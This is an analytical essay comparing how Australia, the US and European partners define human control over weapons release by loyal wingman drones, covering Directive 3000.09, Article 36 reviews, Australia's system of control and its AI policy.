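# Human control over weapons release in allied loyal wingman programs: the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, GCAP and FCAS

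## The aircraft, the programs and the meaning of human control

A loyal wingman is an uncrewed combat aircraft that flies with crewed aircraft and takes tasks from them. Older armed drones, such as the American Reaper, are flown by remote control by a crew on the ground. A loyal wingman instead flies itself using onboard software, and whoever directs it gives it a task, such as searching an area, following an aircraft or carrying a missile to a given point. Americans call these aircraft collaborative combat aircraft, or CCA, and Australians and Europeans now use that name too. The planners of Europe's Future Combat Air System (FCAS) called theirs a remote carrier.

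A wingman may carry only sensors or jamming equipment, but if it carries missiles or bombs, its owner has to settle what a person must decide before it releases one. Seven American allies face that problem through three programs. Australia has the MQ-28 Ghost Bat. Britain, Italy and Japan are designing a crewed fighter in the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), and wingmen could fly with it. Germany, France and Spain set out in FCAS to build a fighter, remote carriers and a network to connect them. All seven governments say that people will keep control over the use of force, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

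### Why air forces want loyal wingmen

The main attraction of loyal wingmen is numbers. *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes the Ghost Bat's purpose as added combat mass, which lets an air force field more sensors and missiles than its pilots alone could carry and spread a mission over crewed and uncrewed aircraft. *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (Australian Department of Defence, 2025) adds the safety of crews, since a wingman has no crew to lose if it is shot down. It can fly ahead within range of enemy missiles and send sensor data back to a fighter or radar aircraft that stays out of range.

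This arrangement also makes control harder. The person in charge may be many kilometres behind the weapon while flying their own aircraft or watching several wingmen. They also depend on a radio link that a capable enemy will try to jam. Every task handed to software eases that burden, but some of those tasks matter much more than others.

### An attack, step by step

An attack from the air runs through eight steps. Software can take part in all of them.

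1. **Detect.** A sensor picks up an object. It may be a radar or an infrared sensor that finds aircraft by their heat, like the one Newdick and Rogoway noticed in the nose of an MQ-28. A person can choose where to search and whether to switch on a radar, which gives away the searcher's own position. Software does nearly all the rest.
2. **Track.** Software joins successive detections into one moving object with a position, speed and heading. When several aircraft cross paths, it can attach the label of one to another. The person at the display normally sees the finished track and has no easy way to notice the mistake.
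3. **Identify.** The track has to become a fighter, an airliner or a friend. An electronic query can confirm a friend whose transponder answers with the right code. Silence proves little, because transponders fail and civil aircraft do not carry the military kind. Flight path, radar emissions and heat image add evidence. Software can combine all this into a label, which a person can accept, reject or hold back until more evidence arrives.
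4. **Assign.** Someone matches the target to an aircraft and a weapon. This may be the pilot of a nearby fighter or a battle manager, an officer who directs other aircraft in the air fight, for example from an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft. Software can propose the match or make it.
5. **Authorize.** A person decides that the target may be attacked. This is the engagement authorization, and it can cover one aircraft or a whole class of them.
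6. **Release.** The missile or bomb leaves the aircraft. Range, speed and angle have to be right, and computers work these out faster than people do. A person can still give the final command, or leave the moment to the software.
7. **Guide.** The AIM-120, an American medium-range air-to-air missile, flies first towards a predicted point, with corrections from the aircraft that launched it, and then homes on the target with its own radar. A simple satellite-guided bomb flies to coordinates that it received before the drop.
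8. **Assess.** Sensors show whether the target has gone. A person, or software, then decides whether to attack again.

In a crewed fighter, the same pilot often authorizes and releases a weapon with a single press of a button. A loyal wingman separates the two steps. In the Ghost Bat's first bomb drop, Newdick and Rogoway report, the aircraft flew itself to a suitable position, an operator at a ground station authorized the engagement, and the aircraft then released the bomb.

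Authorization gets most of the attention in policy, but its value depends heavily on step 3. If software labels a track as hostile and the person sees only the label, their approval adds little beyond a delay and someone to blame. A person who approves an attack after examining the evidence and checking what else is flying nearby has made a real decision, even if a computer later chooses the moment of launch. Little can be decided after release. Some missiles accept corrections in flight, but a person usually cannot call off the attack in the last seconds.

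### What the terms mean

Military writers use two phrases for the human's place in this sequence. With a person *in the loop*, someone must approve each attack, while with a person *on the loop*, attacks go ahead unless someone watching stops them. If an enemy jams the link, a wingman with a person in the loop holds its fire, but one with a person on the loop can keep attacking unsupervised until the jamming ends, unless its designers have programmed it to stop when the link fails.

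An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. United Nations texts often use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. A wingman that takes off, navigates and lands by itself does not meet this definition as long as a person picks every target, but it does once someone switches on a mode in which software picks them. The label therefore depends at least as much on how the aircraft is used as on the aircraft itself. States have not agreed on one definition, so a government that reserves the term for machines wholly beyond human command can condemn autonomous weapons and still field weapons with a great deal of autonomy.

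*International humanitarian law* (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies regardless of the weapon used. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, and civilian objects from military ones. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, and call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military. In air combat, the duty to distinguish mostly means not shooting down an airliner, while excessive civilian harm can become an issue when wreckage would fall on a town.

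No IHL treaty requires a person to approve each shot. On one reading, the treaties' duties still presuppose human judgment, because deciding whether civilian harm is "excessive" means weighing it against military advantage, and because a commander, unlike a program, can stand trial for getting it wrong. On the opposite reading, the law concerns results and the care people take beforehand, so a commander who knows how a weapon behaves and limits its use accordingly has complied with it. Much of the diplomatic argument about autonomous weapons stems from this disagreement.

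An *Article 36 review* determines whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to conduct this review when they develop or buy a new weapon. All seven allies have joined the protocol, while the United States has not but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Each state reviews its own weapons, no outside body checks the result, and governments seldom publish it. Software makes the review harder because an update can later change how an aircraft identifies targets.

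The international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. They gave the drafting work to a Group of Governmental Experts, which was due to report to the treaty's review conference in 2026.

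### Where the three programs stand

Of the three programs, only the Ghost Bat has a wingman that has fired a weapon. Boeing Defence Australia builds it, and by Newdick and Rogoway's count of 1 December 2026 Australia has contracted for 18: eight Block 1 test aircraft, nine Block 2 aircraft and the first Block 3. In December 2025, just after the aircraft had shot down a target drone with an AIM-120, the Australian Department of Defence announced about A$1.4 billion for the program, including six Block 2 aircraft that it calls operational and the Block 3 prototype. Block 3 will have internal weapons bays so that it can carry weapons without becoming easier to detect on radar. Boeing has indicated that the bays could hold two AIM-120s or four small bombs. The Ghost Bat is not yet in regular service, and the government presents the new aircraft as the foundation for an operational force.

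In July 2026, the three GCAP governments gave Edgewing an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion to finish the concept phase and continue detailed design, Kington (2026) reports in *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*. Edgewing is a joint venture of Britain's BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and Japan's JAIEC. A £686 million stop-gap contract had funded the work through the spring while the partners waited for a late British spending plan, which committed £8.6 billion over four years. In October, Edgewing opened the first of three planned engineering sites in Turin, according to West (2026), in *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*. Delivery is planned for 2035. All of this concerns the crewed fighter, and none of the contract terms Kington reports covers a wingman. The rules on weapons release for GCAP therefore have to come from the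 three countries' national policies, because there is no common aircraft yet.

Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel launched FCAS in 2017. The plan combined a new fighter with uncrewed loyal wingmen and a "combat cloud" (Shephard Media, *FCAS future fighter jet collapse*). The combat cloud consists of data links between warplanes and the associated software (Loeve and Rinke, 2026, *Franco-German defense cooperation under strain as Macron, Merz meet*). On 8 June 2026, German officials said that Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz had agreed to drop the joint fighter at the centre of the program. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) values the whole project at €100 billion and attributes the failure to a long dispute over control and specifications between France's Dassault Aviation and Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain. The air forces also wanted different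 aircraft, and Merz said that Germany did not need a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier.

The FCAS network, or combat cloud, survived the end of the joint fighter. A German official quoted in Space War's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* called it the actual core of FCAS, a "nervous system" for aircraft and drones. That was a convenient claim in the week the fighter was abandoned, and Rinke's European source spoke of a face-saving solution in which the remaining parts would keep the FCAS name. But the claim has some substance. On 17 July, Paris and Berlin undertook to define a common standard through which fighters, collaborative combat aircraft and remote carriers could work together, according to the *Conclusion of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council* (2026) from the Bundesregierung, the German federal government. The Miami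 Herald's *France, Germany expand defence partnership as Europe seeks more military autonomy* (2026) reports that Macron said the same day that work on the cloud was progressing. Spain will continue with it too, Fernández (2026) reports in *Espanya continuarà creant un núvol de combat aeri*. The existing contracts end in 2026, according to Sprenger (2026) in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, so any work that continues will need new ones.

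The network may well matter more for control over weapons than the fighter did, since target tracks, approvals and orders to stop would all travel over it. But the partners no longer plan to connect a shared crewed fighter to it. Tran (2026) reports in *After the Fighter, the Tank* that France is putting €628 million of its 2027 budget into an improved Rafale whose technology should contribute to a national successor. Germany, meanwhile, is sounding out the terms for joining GCAP, according to onvista's *Pistorius will schnell Klarheit über Kampfjet-Kooperation* (2026).

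### Five questions and two test cases

The phrase "a human stays in control" is true of almost any arrangement in which someone gave an order at some point. Readers can learn more about a policy by asking five questions than by relying on that phrase.

1. **Who must judge?** It could be the pilot of the nearest fighter, a battle manager, or a commander who wrote the orders the day before.
2. **At what moment?** A judgment made before take-off rests on a forecast of what will be in the sky. One made seconds before launch rests on current evidence, but leaves little time to think about it.
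3. **Does each attack need its own approval?** If one approval can cover several attacks, the limits on time, area and type of target have to do the work that the person would otherwise do shot by shot.
4. **Who reviews the weapon before it enters service?** It matters whether lawyers and testers can stop a weapon or only comment on it, and whether they look again after a software change.
5. **Is the rule law, or can someone waive it?** A treaty binds a state until it withdraws. A ministry can rewrite its own directive, and some directives name the official who may grant an exception.

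Two invented cases show what the answers mean in the air.

In **case A**, a person approves one identified aircraft as a target, and the wingman picks the moment of launch. The person has done steps 3 and 5, and software does step 6. There is a person in the loop because someone approved this particular attack, and the wingman is not acting as an autonomous weapon system because a human chose the target. The weak point is the gap between approval and launch. Hardly anything can change in two seconds, but in three minutes the target may turn for home across a neutral border, an airliner may pass behind it, or the software may confuse its track with another. A policy that permits case A therefore needs to specify how long an approval lasts and whether the person can take it back.

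In **case B**, a person authorizes the wingman in advance to attack any hostile aircraft inside a set area for ten minutes. The person defines "hostile", but software selects the targets by deciding which aircraft meet that definition, so the wingman is acting as an autonomous weapon system. A supervisor may be on the loop while the link holds, but the case does not require one.

Case B has a serious defence. Commanders already declare zones in which pilots may fire at anything they have not identified as a friend, and over a closed stretch of ocean in wartime there may be no civilians to endanger. The limits are also real, since a wingman with two missiles can attack at most two aircraft. In a fast fight against many opponents, a person who has to approve every shot may do so too late.

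The objection to this is that the person giving the authorization cannot know what will enter the area before it expires. An airliner at 850 kilometres an hour covers about 140 kilometres in ten minutes, so one that was far away when the authorization began can be in the middle of the area before it ends. A pilot there can look again at an odd track, hold fire and be held accountable for the choice, whereas the wingman applies whatever test of hostility its software contains, even in situations its developers did not foresee. The weight of this objection depends largely on how reliable step 3 is under jamming, with failed transponders and in crowded airspace, and outsiders can learn very little about that from trials on a cleared test range.

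## The American rule of appropriate human judgment

The United States belongs to none of the three programs, but its Air Force is developing its own wingmen. The country also has the world's oldest policy on weapons that select their own targets, Directive 3000.09, an internal order that binds the Department of Defense and the armed forces under it. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023.

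In 2026 it became unclear how long that text would last. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo in January on speeding up military AI. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) concluded that the memo had "apparently removed" the directive's central requirement of human judgment. That conclusion was at least premature, since later in March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave the January 2023 version as the latest. On 5 June President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Those orders would make little sense if the January memo had already displaced the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending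 in July. The 2023 text therefore gives the American rule as it stood that summer, but a successor could change any part of it.

Opinions differ on how much the directive will change. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026), Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 revision, sees more continuity than change in the president's order. Senator Gallego (2026) was more concerned and wrote to Hegseth about the risks a rapid update could pose to American troops, allies and partners. He asked what would offset those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment.

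### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects their targets. It uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, which includes operator-supervised weapons, where a person on the loop can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected.

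The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones selected, determine when to fire and guide the missile to its target. Homing missiles also count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that makes the seeker likely to find only the selected target when it switches on.

A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a target group, but a general class of target or a particular model of aircraft does not. A pilot who selects a formation of four fighters can therefore let the wingman decide when to attack each one, without anyone approving the individual shots, and the wingman still counts as semi-autonomous.

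The class also depends on the weapon's intended use, which may be narrower than its capabilities. According to Just Security, some weapons capable of full autonomy are in service as semi-autonomous ones only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. Inspecting such an aircraft might not reveal its class. The directive partly addresses this problem. It requires a weapon designed with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes to get the same approvals as an autonomous one, and it prohibits commanders from using or modifying a weapon beyond the terms of its approval.

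### Who must judge, when, and how often

The directive's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines 17 other terms but not "appropriate". The directive assigns this judgment to commanders as well as operators, so either the pilot flying beside the wingman or a distant officer who approved the mission may exercise it. The judgment must come before the use of force, but the directive sets no other limit on timing, so it can be made before take-off.

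The directive also does not require separate approval for each attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the words "human in the loop" do not appear in the directive and that his office left them out on purpose, although senior officials sometimes talk as if the requirement existed. His example is a future air-to-air missile fired where communications are jammed. The missile turns on its seeker, searches for a target with image-recognition software and attacks what it finds, and nobody can overrule it after launch. In his view, the human judgment is already complete by then, because a commander authorized the use of force and an operator chose to launch.

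Horowitz's case is partly practical. The United States is preparing for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific in which it would lack reliable communications, and a weapon that needs an operator's permission to fire is useless when it cannot contact one. Speed is another reason. The Navy's Phalanx, an automatic gun that has protected ships since 1980, normally fires under direct human control, but when more missiles or aircraft arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch it to a mode in which it engages them by itself. Horowitz also argues that many guided weapons already in service would fail a stricter test, which is why Washington has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) recounts American diplomats' further argument that the law of armed conflict already requires human judgment where it matters,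 and that people remain responsible whatever the machine does. In Geneva in March 2026, the diplomats proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care".

The Phalanx shows that a person can make a real decision without approving each shot, but it is a weaker precedent for a wingman than Horowitz's argument requires. The gun sits on the ship it defends and fires at things that come close to the ship, and the operator who switched it on is aboard. A wingman can carry its missiles far from the person responsible for them, into airspace that person has never seen.

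The directive relies on limits rather than requiring an operator to approve each shot. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Displays must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Lieber Institute interprets these requirements as a duty to keep people able to intervene and override. The wording does not go quite that far, since operator-supervised weapons are only one type of autonomous weapon the directive permits. However, the department's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

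### Who reviews the weapon

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding, on top of the checks that every American weapon goes through. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it before fielding.

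At the development stage, these officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target. They also require a preliminary legal review and plans for testing. Before the weapon is fielded, operators must have demonstrated that they can exercise that judgment with the actual displays, training and procedures. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers must have finished their review. The weapon cannot go ahead without the officials' approval.

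A wingman must go through both reviews again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it substantially outside what the officials approved, or if a semi-autonomous aircraft gains a mode in which it selects targets itself. Smaller changes need only testing. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially", so for an aircraft whose software changes often, the officials' reading of that word will largely determine which updates require new reviews. Research and early prototypes are exempt from the reviews, but using a prototype in operations counts as fielding.

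Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons for the local defence of bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles on deployment;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

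The two defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. A wingman that automatically shot down missiles heading for the crewed fighter beside it would probably need no senior review. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser, because it does not require the defence to be local or the attack to be sudden. A supervised wingman that fired on enemy fighters threatening another wingman might qualify, if a fighter with a pilot inside counts as a materiel target. The directive leaves the definition of that term to the department's general dictionary.

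Outsiders have almost no way to check how strictly officials apply these rules. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, Breaking Defense reported in 2023. When reporters asked again after the revision, the department declined to say which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

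### Whether the rule is law

The directive is policy, so the executive branch can rewrite it without asking Congress. In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The requirements for human judgment, testing and ordinary legal review are set out elsewhere in the directive and would still apply. But senior officials would no longer verify that the weapon met them, at a time when the services would be in a hurry.

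Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would write both the standard of appropriate judgment and the review process into law. The House committee's version leaves far more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought the Senate text was uncertain to pass. The law of armed conflict binds American forces whatever happens to the bill or the directive.

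### Cases A and B under the American rule

The Air Force seems to plan more supervision for its own collaborative combat aircraft than the directive demands. Horowitz describes these aircraft as autonomous in flight and in many other tasks, while a pilot flying with them still oversees the use of force. He does not say whether "oversees" means approving every shot or only watching. He also recalls a senior Air Force official who spoke of the service's commitment to "meaningful human control". He gives this as an example of leaders saying things that do not reflect official policy, so it is poor evidence of a firm Air Force rule.

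Case A, in which a person approves one identified aircraft and the wingman picks the moment of launch, is permitted and needs no senior review as long as the wingman has no autonomous mode. The directive lists deciding when to fire among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. It sets no fixed time limit on an approval, but the wingman must stop or request approval again if it cannot finish the engagement within the intended time and area. Operators must also have a way to deactivate functions, which is close to, but not quite, a right to withdraw an approval.

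Case B is also permitted, but under stricter conditions. "Any hostile aircraft" inside an area is a general class rather than a specific target group, so a wingman with this authorization is an autonomous weapon system. It would need both senior reviews unless it was both supervised and purely defensive, or the deputy secretary granted a waiver. If the officials approved unsupervised use, it could keep attacking after the link failed, until its ten-minute authorization expired.

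Horowitz discusses nearly the same situation. He imagines a commander sending a second generation of collaborative combat aircraft into an active war zone with authority to attack enemy bombers, and he holds the commander responsible for what the aircraft do. His version is easier than case B because a bomber has a recognizable shape, and testers can measure how often software mistakes something else for one. It is much harder to test whether software can identify a hostile aircraft, because hostility depends on whose aircraft it is and what it is doing.

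### The missing minimum

Critics' main objection to the directive is that "appropriate" sets no minimum standard. Liang notes that the term has lacked a clear definition, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons. A ministry that decides for itself what is appropriate can lower the standard without changing the text. This is awkward for allies, because two governments could both promise appropriate judgment while one wants a pilot to approve every shot and the other accepts an order given the day before.

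The United States replies that no single minimum of human control would suit all weapons. The Lieber Institute gives the example of a defensive system shooting at drones, which may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition circling over a city in search of a target. A minimum low enough for a defensive system such as a ship's gun to work would be too low to protect people in the city.

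The same article also describes how oversight can weaken. During the Gaza war, Israel's Lavender system produced tens of thousands of potential human targets, and operators often spent about twenty seconds on each before authorizing a strike. Critics of flexible standards can fairly cite this case. But because people approved those targets, the process would have met a rule that only required a person to approve each attack. A useful minimum would also have to cover the evidence the person sees and the time they have to examine it.

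The reply is right about a universal minimum, but it does not rule out a minimum for one kind of weapon. Officials could set rules for wingmen alone on how long an approval lasts, what evidence the pilot must see and what the aircraft does when it loses its link. The Senate committee's draft would partly do this by requiring human supervision, a means of intervening or terminating, fail-safe manual control and records of how the system selected its targets. Read strictly, it would rule out Horowitz's missile that nobody can overrule, and a wingman in case B would have trouble complying once an enemy jammed its link. The 2023 directive already allows the Pentagon's reviewers to impose such conditions on a particular aircraft, but it does not require them to do so, or to tell an ally or the public if they have.

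## Australia's rule of control over the whole life of a weapon

Australia has published no counterpart to the American directive. Its public documents do not sort weapons into classes or require special approval from senior officials for a weapon that selects its own targets. Australian officials argue instead that people control a weapon from the decision to buy it through to the review after its use, and that the moment of release is one point of control among many.

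Australian diplomats called this the "system of control" in a working paper they took to the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva in March 2019. Digital Watch's record of the session, *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), quotes their description of a system that "incrementally builds upon itself", with controls added during design, development, training and use. A 2018 paper had already explained how Australia reviews new weapons. Devitt and Copeland (2022), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, quote the Australian Defence Force (ADF) as saying that the purpose of both papers was to show that existing humanitarian law is sufficient for current and foreseeable weapons. Australia therefore described the system mainly to argue against new treaty law rather than to instruct pilots, which helps to explain why the description is vague about the pilot's role.

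### What people control at each stage

Sanders (2024), a legal researcher and former Australian Army legal officer, describes the system in detail in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*. Sanders counts nine stages and uses a rifle as an example. Before a soldier fires it, the government has decided to buy it, testers have checked that it performs as expected and meets legal standards, someone has trained the soldier, and commanders have set limits on when and how the soldier may shoot. The 2019 paper applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons.

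The first control over a wingman is the government's choice of what to buy and for what purpose, which it sets out in white papers and strategic reviews. This choice can determine whether the aircraft fires weapons at all, since a government can buy it unarmed, but does not govern individual shots.

During design, people can make certain attacks impossible, which no operator can do later. Sanders gives the example of proportionality, the duty to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. This weighing is not arithmetic, and the value of a target changes with the time, the place and the state of the battle. If software cannot assess those things, engineers or commanders can set a control in advance that blocks strikes that depend on them. The control might, for instance, stop a wingman from releasing a bomb near a town or a missile outside a closed area.

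Testers then measure how the aircraft performs, and lawyers decide whether that performance satisfies the law. Sanders points out that this is fairly simple for a bullet, which hits its target a certain number of times at a given distance. With an autonomous weapon, reviewers have to ask whether the software recognizes the objects it is programmed to attack and whether it can detect when to abort because something else has come within the radius of likely damage. Someone also has to decide how often the software may be wrong, which testing cannot determine.

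Training affects control less directly. Devitt and Copeland argue that a thorough legal review includes making sure that operators understand a weapon's functions and limits. They also argue that the law obliges users to be reasonably confident of how a weapon will behave before they deploy it. For example, a battle manager who knows that a wingman tends to confuse tracks when aircraft cross paths can keep it away from crowded airspace.

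Rules of engagement, the orders on when and against whom forces may use weapons, are written much later, for a known conflict. Together with targeting directives, they can limit a wingman to an area, a period or a type of target. Sanders expects these orders to need far more detail for autonomous weapons than for other weapons, because they will have to specify the permitted uses and the targeting steps in which a commander may rely on software.

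The system is least definite about the attack itself. Sanders reads the 2019 paper as reflecting the idea that the law does not always require direct human control when a weapon takes effect. On this view, a fully autonomous weapon with the right design and limits on deployment could lawfully carry out lethal strikes without human intervention after the decision to deploy it.

After an operation, an evaluation uses what happened to inform the earlier stages. It can lead to corrected software, narrower orders or a grounded fleet, although it cannot undo a bad shot.

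### Legal reviews

This system relies heavily on Article 36 reviews, because a treaty requires Australia to conduct them and the government has promised to abide by them. The Department of Defence told a parliamentary subcommittee that it reviews new and "materially modified" weapons before acquiring them and before using them in operations, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*. The government says it will not deploy a weapon it cannot use lawfully, and it repeated that promise to the United Nations in August 2025, in *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2025).

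By August 2025 Australia had hosted three annual expert workshops on legal review, in Sydney and Geneva. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the workshop that ADF lawyers convened in Sydney in April 2024. Copeland, an Australian colonel, chaired it, and experts from eight states attended.

Outsiders still cannot see the reviews. The Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent public body, raised this secrecy with the subcommittee and added that no mechanism ensures that states conduct reviews at all. The commission's *Australia and Lethal Autonomous Weaponry* (2024) says Australia relies too heavily on these reviews.

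Someone also has to decide when a software update amounts to a material modification. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion forum, urged Defence to publish a trigger for new reviews when engineers update, retrain or replace the model behind a system that recommends targets. A wingman needs such a trigger at least as much, because the person directing it may see no sign of the change.

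### The 2026 policy on responsible use of AI

The Australian Department of Defence published its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) in March 2026, although the copyright notice is dated 2025. The policy is the closest thing Australia has to a general rule. It applies to all AI in the department and the ADF, from office software to weapons, and has three requirements.

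The first is lawfulness under both Australian and international law, at every stage from research to decommissioning. For AI in weapons, staff must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether an Article 36 review is necessary and at what stages. The wording allows for several reviews over a weapon's life but does not list the changes that would require a review.

The second requirement is to follow five principles. An identifiable official must be accountable for outcomes, and staff must consider the effects on people. The technology must be explainable, which here means people can trace how inputs lead to outputs. It must also work reliably in well-defined uses, with provision for failure and interference, and its design must let people detect and correct unintended bias and harm.

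The third is that controls be proportionate to risk. They include testing, training, reporting and reviews after incidents, in layers that closely resemble the 2019 system of control.

The named official, the Accountable Officer, is the most substantial addition to what Australia had already published. Sanders had warned in 2024 that a system with many stages can spread accountability so widely that everyone assumes legal compliance is someone else's responsibility. Under the policy, one official is accountable for a capability at each point in its life. That officer can delegate tasks but not accountability, and must document, accept and communicate the technology's risks and limits before handing it to the next officer. Everyone else remains accountable for their own contribution.

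This works well on the ground, but in the air it is less clear who the officer is. The policy's examples are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who buy and maintain equipment and would not be directing a wingman during a fight. The policy does not connect their accountability to the battle manager or pilot who gives the aircraft its task.

It also has no rule on weapons release. It does not mention who may authorize an engagement, whether an approval can cover several targets, or what a weapon should do when it loses its link. The closest passage is on "control models", the ways a person and an AI system interact. Examples include a person in or on the loop, human-machine teaming, and machine-machine teaming. The Accountable Officer must ensure that the control model suits the technology's purpose, capabilities and limits.

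That resembles the American standard of "appropriate" judgment, but the safeguard is different. Australia makes one official answerable for choosing the degree of human control, and that official could face consequences afterwards for a bad choice. The policy does not require a second official to agree beforehand, whereas the Pentagon's directive requires several senior officials to check the choice before certain weapons go ahead.

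The gap dates back to at least 2019, when the Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF) promised, in a document that Devitt and Copeland quote, to keep evaluating which decisions machines could make and which people had to make. In its concept for robotic and autonomous systems, the Australian Defence Force (2021) said that defining how it would command and control them was critical to exploiting them.

### From reconnaissance to missiles

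The Ghost Bat first flew in February 2021, before that question was answered. It followed a pre-programmed route under remote supervision. Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts, then the RAAF's head of capability, said that the ethical and legal issues had to be resolved as fast as the technology developed.

In July 2024 the government seemed to have avoided the hardest of those issues. *No weapons for the Ghost Bat as drone program shifts to recon* (Nelson, 2024) relayed a report in *The Australian* that the aircraft would carry no weapons and would instead do intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. A government source told the newspaper that Defence would face fewer hurdles because the aircraft would not need "rules of engagement" for its weapons. The source also linked the change to Boeing's failure to win a place in an American program for autonomous combat jets, so legal difficulty was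 at most one of several reasons.

The report relied on an unnamed source, and Boeing did not confirm it. A spokesperson said the company was developing the aircraft for a number of ADF missions and remained committed to autonomous combat aircraft. An unarmed Ghost Bat would not have removed the problem of control entirely. If its sensors mislabel an aircraft and a fighter fires on that label, the mistake is the same as if the Ghost Bat had fired, even though the fighter pilot's rules of engagement govern the shot.

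The plan to keep the Ghost Bat unarmed, if it was ever firm, did not last. In 2025 ministers said the aircraft should destroy targets. That December it fired a missile at a target drone, and the program received new government funding. Two months later, Arthur (2026) reported in *Australia prepares for next batch of 'Ghost Bat' warplane buddy drones* that the RAAF was on track to have ten operational aircraft by 2028. Defence published its AI policy in March. By Roberts's test the public rules had fallen behind, because the aircraft had fired a missile before Defence published even general principles for the AI in it.

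Neither that policy nor the 2025 submission to the UN specifies who must authorize the use of the Ghost Bat's weapons in service. Newdick and Rogoway report that the operator who authorized its first bomb drop was a Boeing employee at an American naval test range. That is evidence of how a manufacturer ran a trial, not of RAAF doctrine.

### Whether early control is enough

The best argument for spreading control over a weapon's whole life is that some mistakes are easier to catch early. If software mistakes distant airliners for bombers, testers on the ground have a much better chance of discovering the fault than a pilot has in the seconds before launch, and a rule that requires only a final approval would leave it in place. Early controls also keep working when communications are jammed, since an aircraft programmed never to fire outside a given area keeps to that limit after its supervisor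 has lost the link.

*Autonomous control is human control* (2018), an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), makes the legal version of this argument. Launching an attack remains a human decision when a weapon selects its own targets, though a different kind of decision. An operator may still choose individual targets, or may make a broader decision, closer to setting a policy, that software applies to each target. The human attackers have the same legal duties in both cases. The ICRC itself draws a different conclusion, and in 2023 its president joined the UN Secretary-General in calling for new binding rules.

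Commanders also have their own reasons to want control. In a statement from late 2018, *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, Australia's delegation in Geneva argued that uncontrolled or unpredictable systems "have no military utility". This is true of a weapon that might attack its own side. The argument is less reassuring for a weapon that works nearly all the time, because an air force in a desperate fight could tolerate a small rate of error even if it endangered civilians, such as passengers on an airliner.

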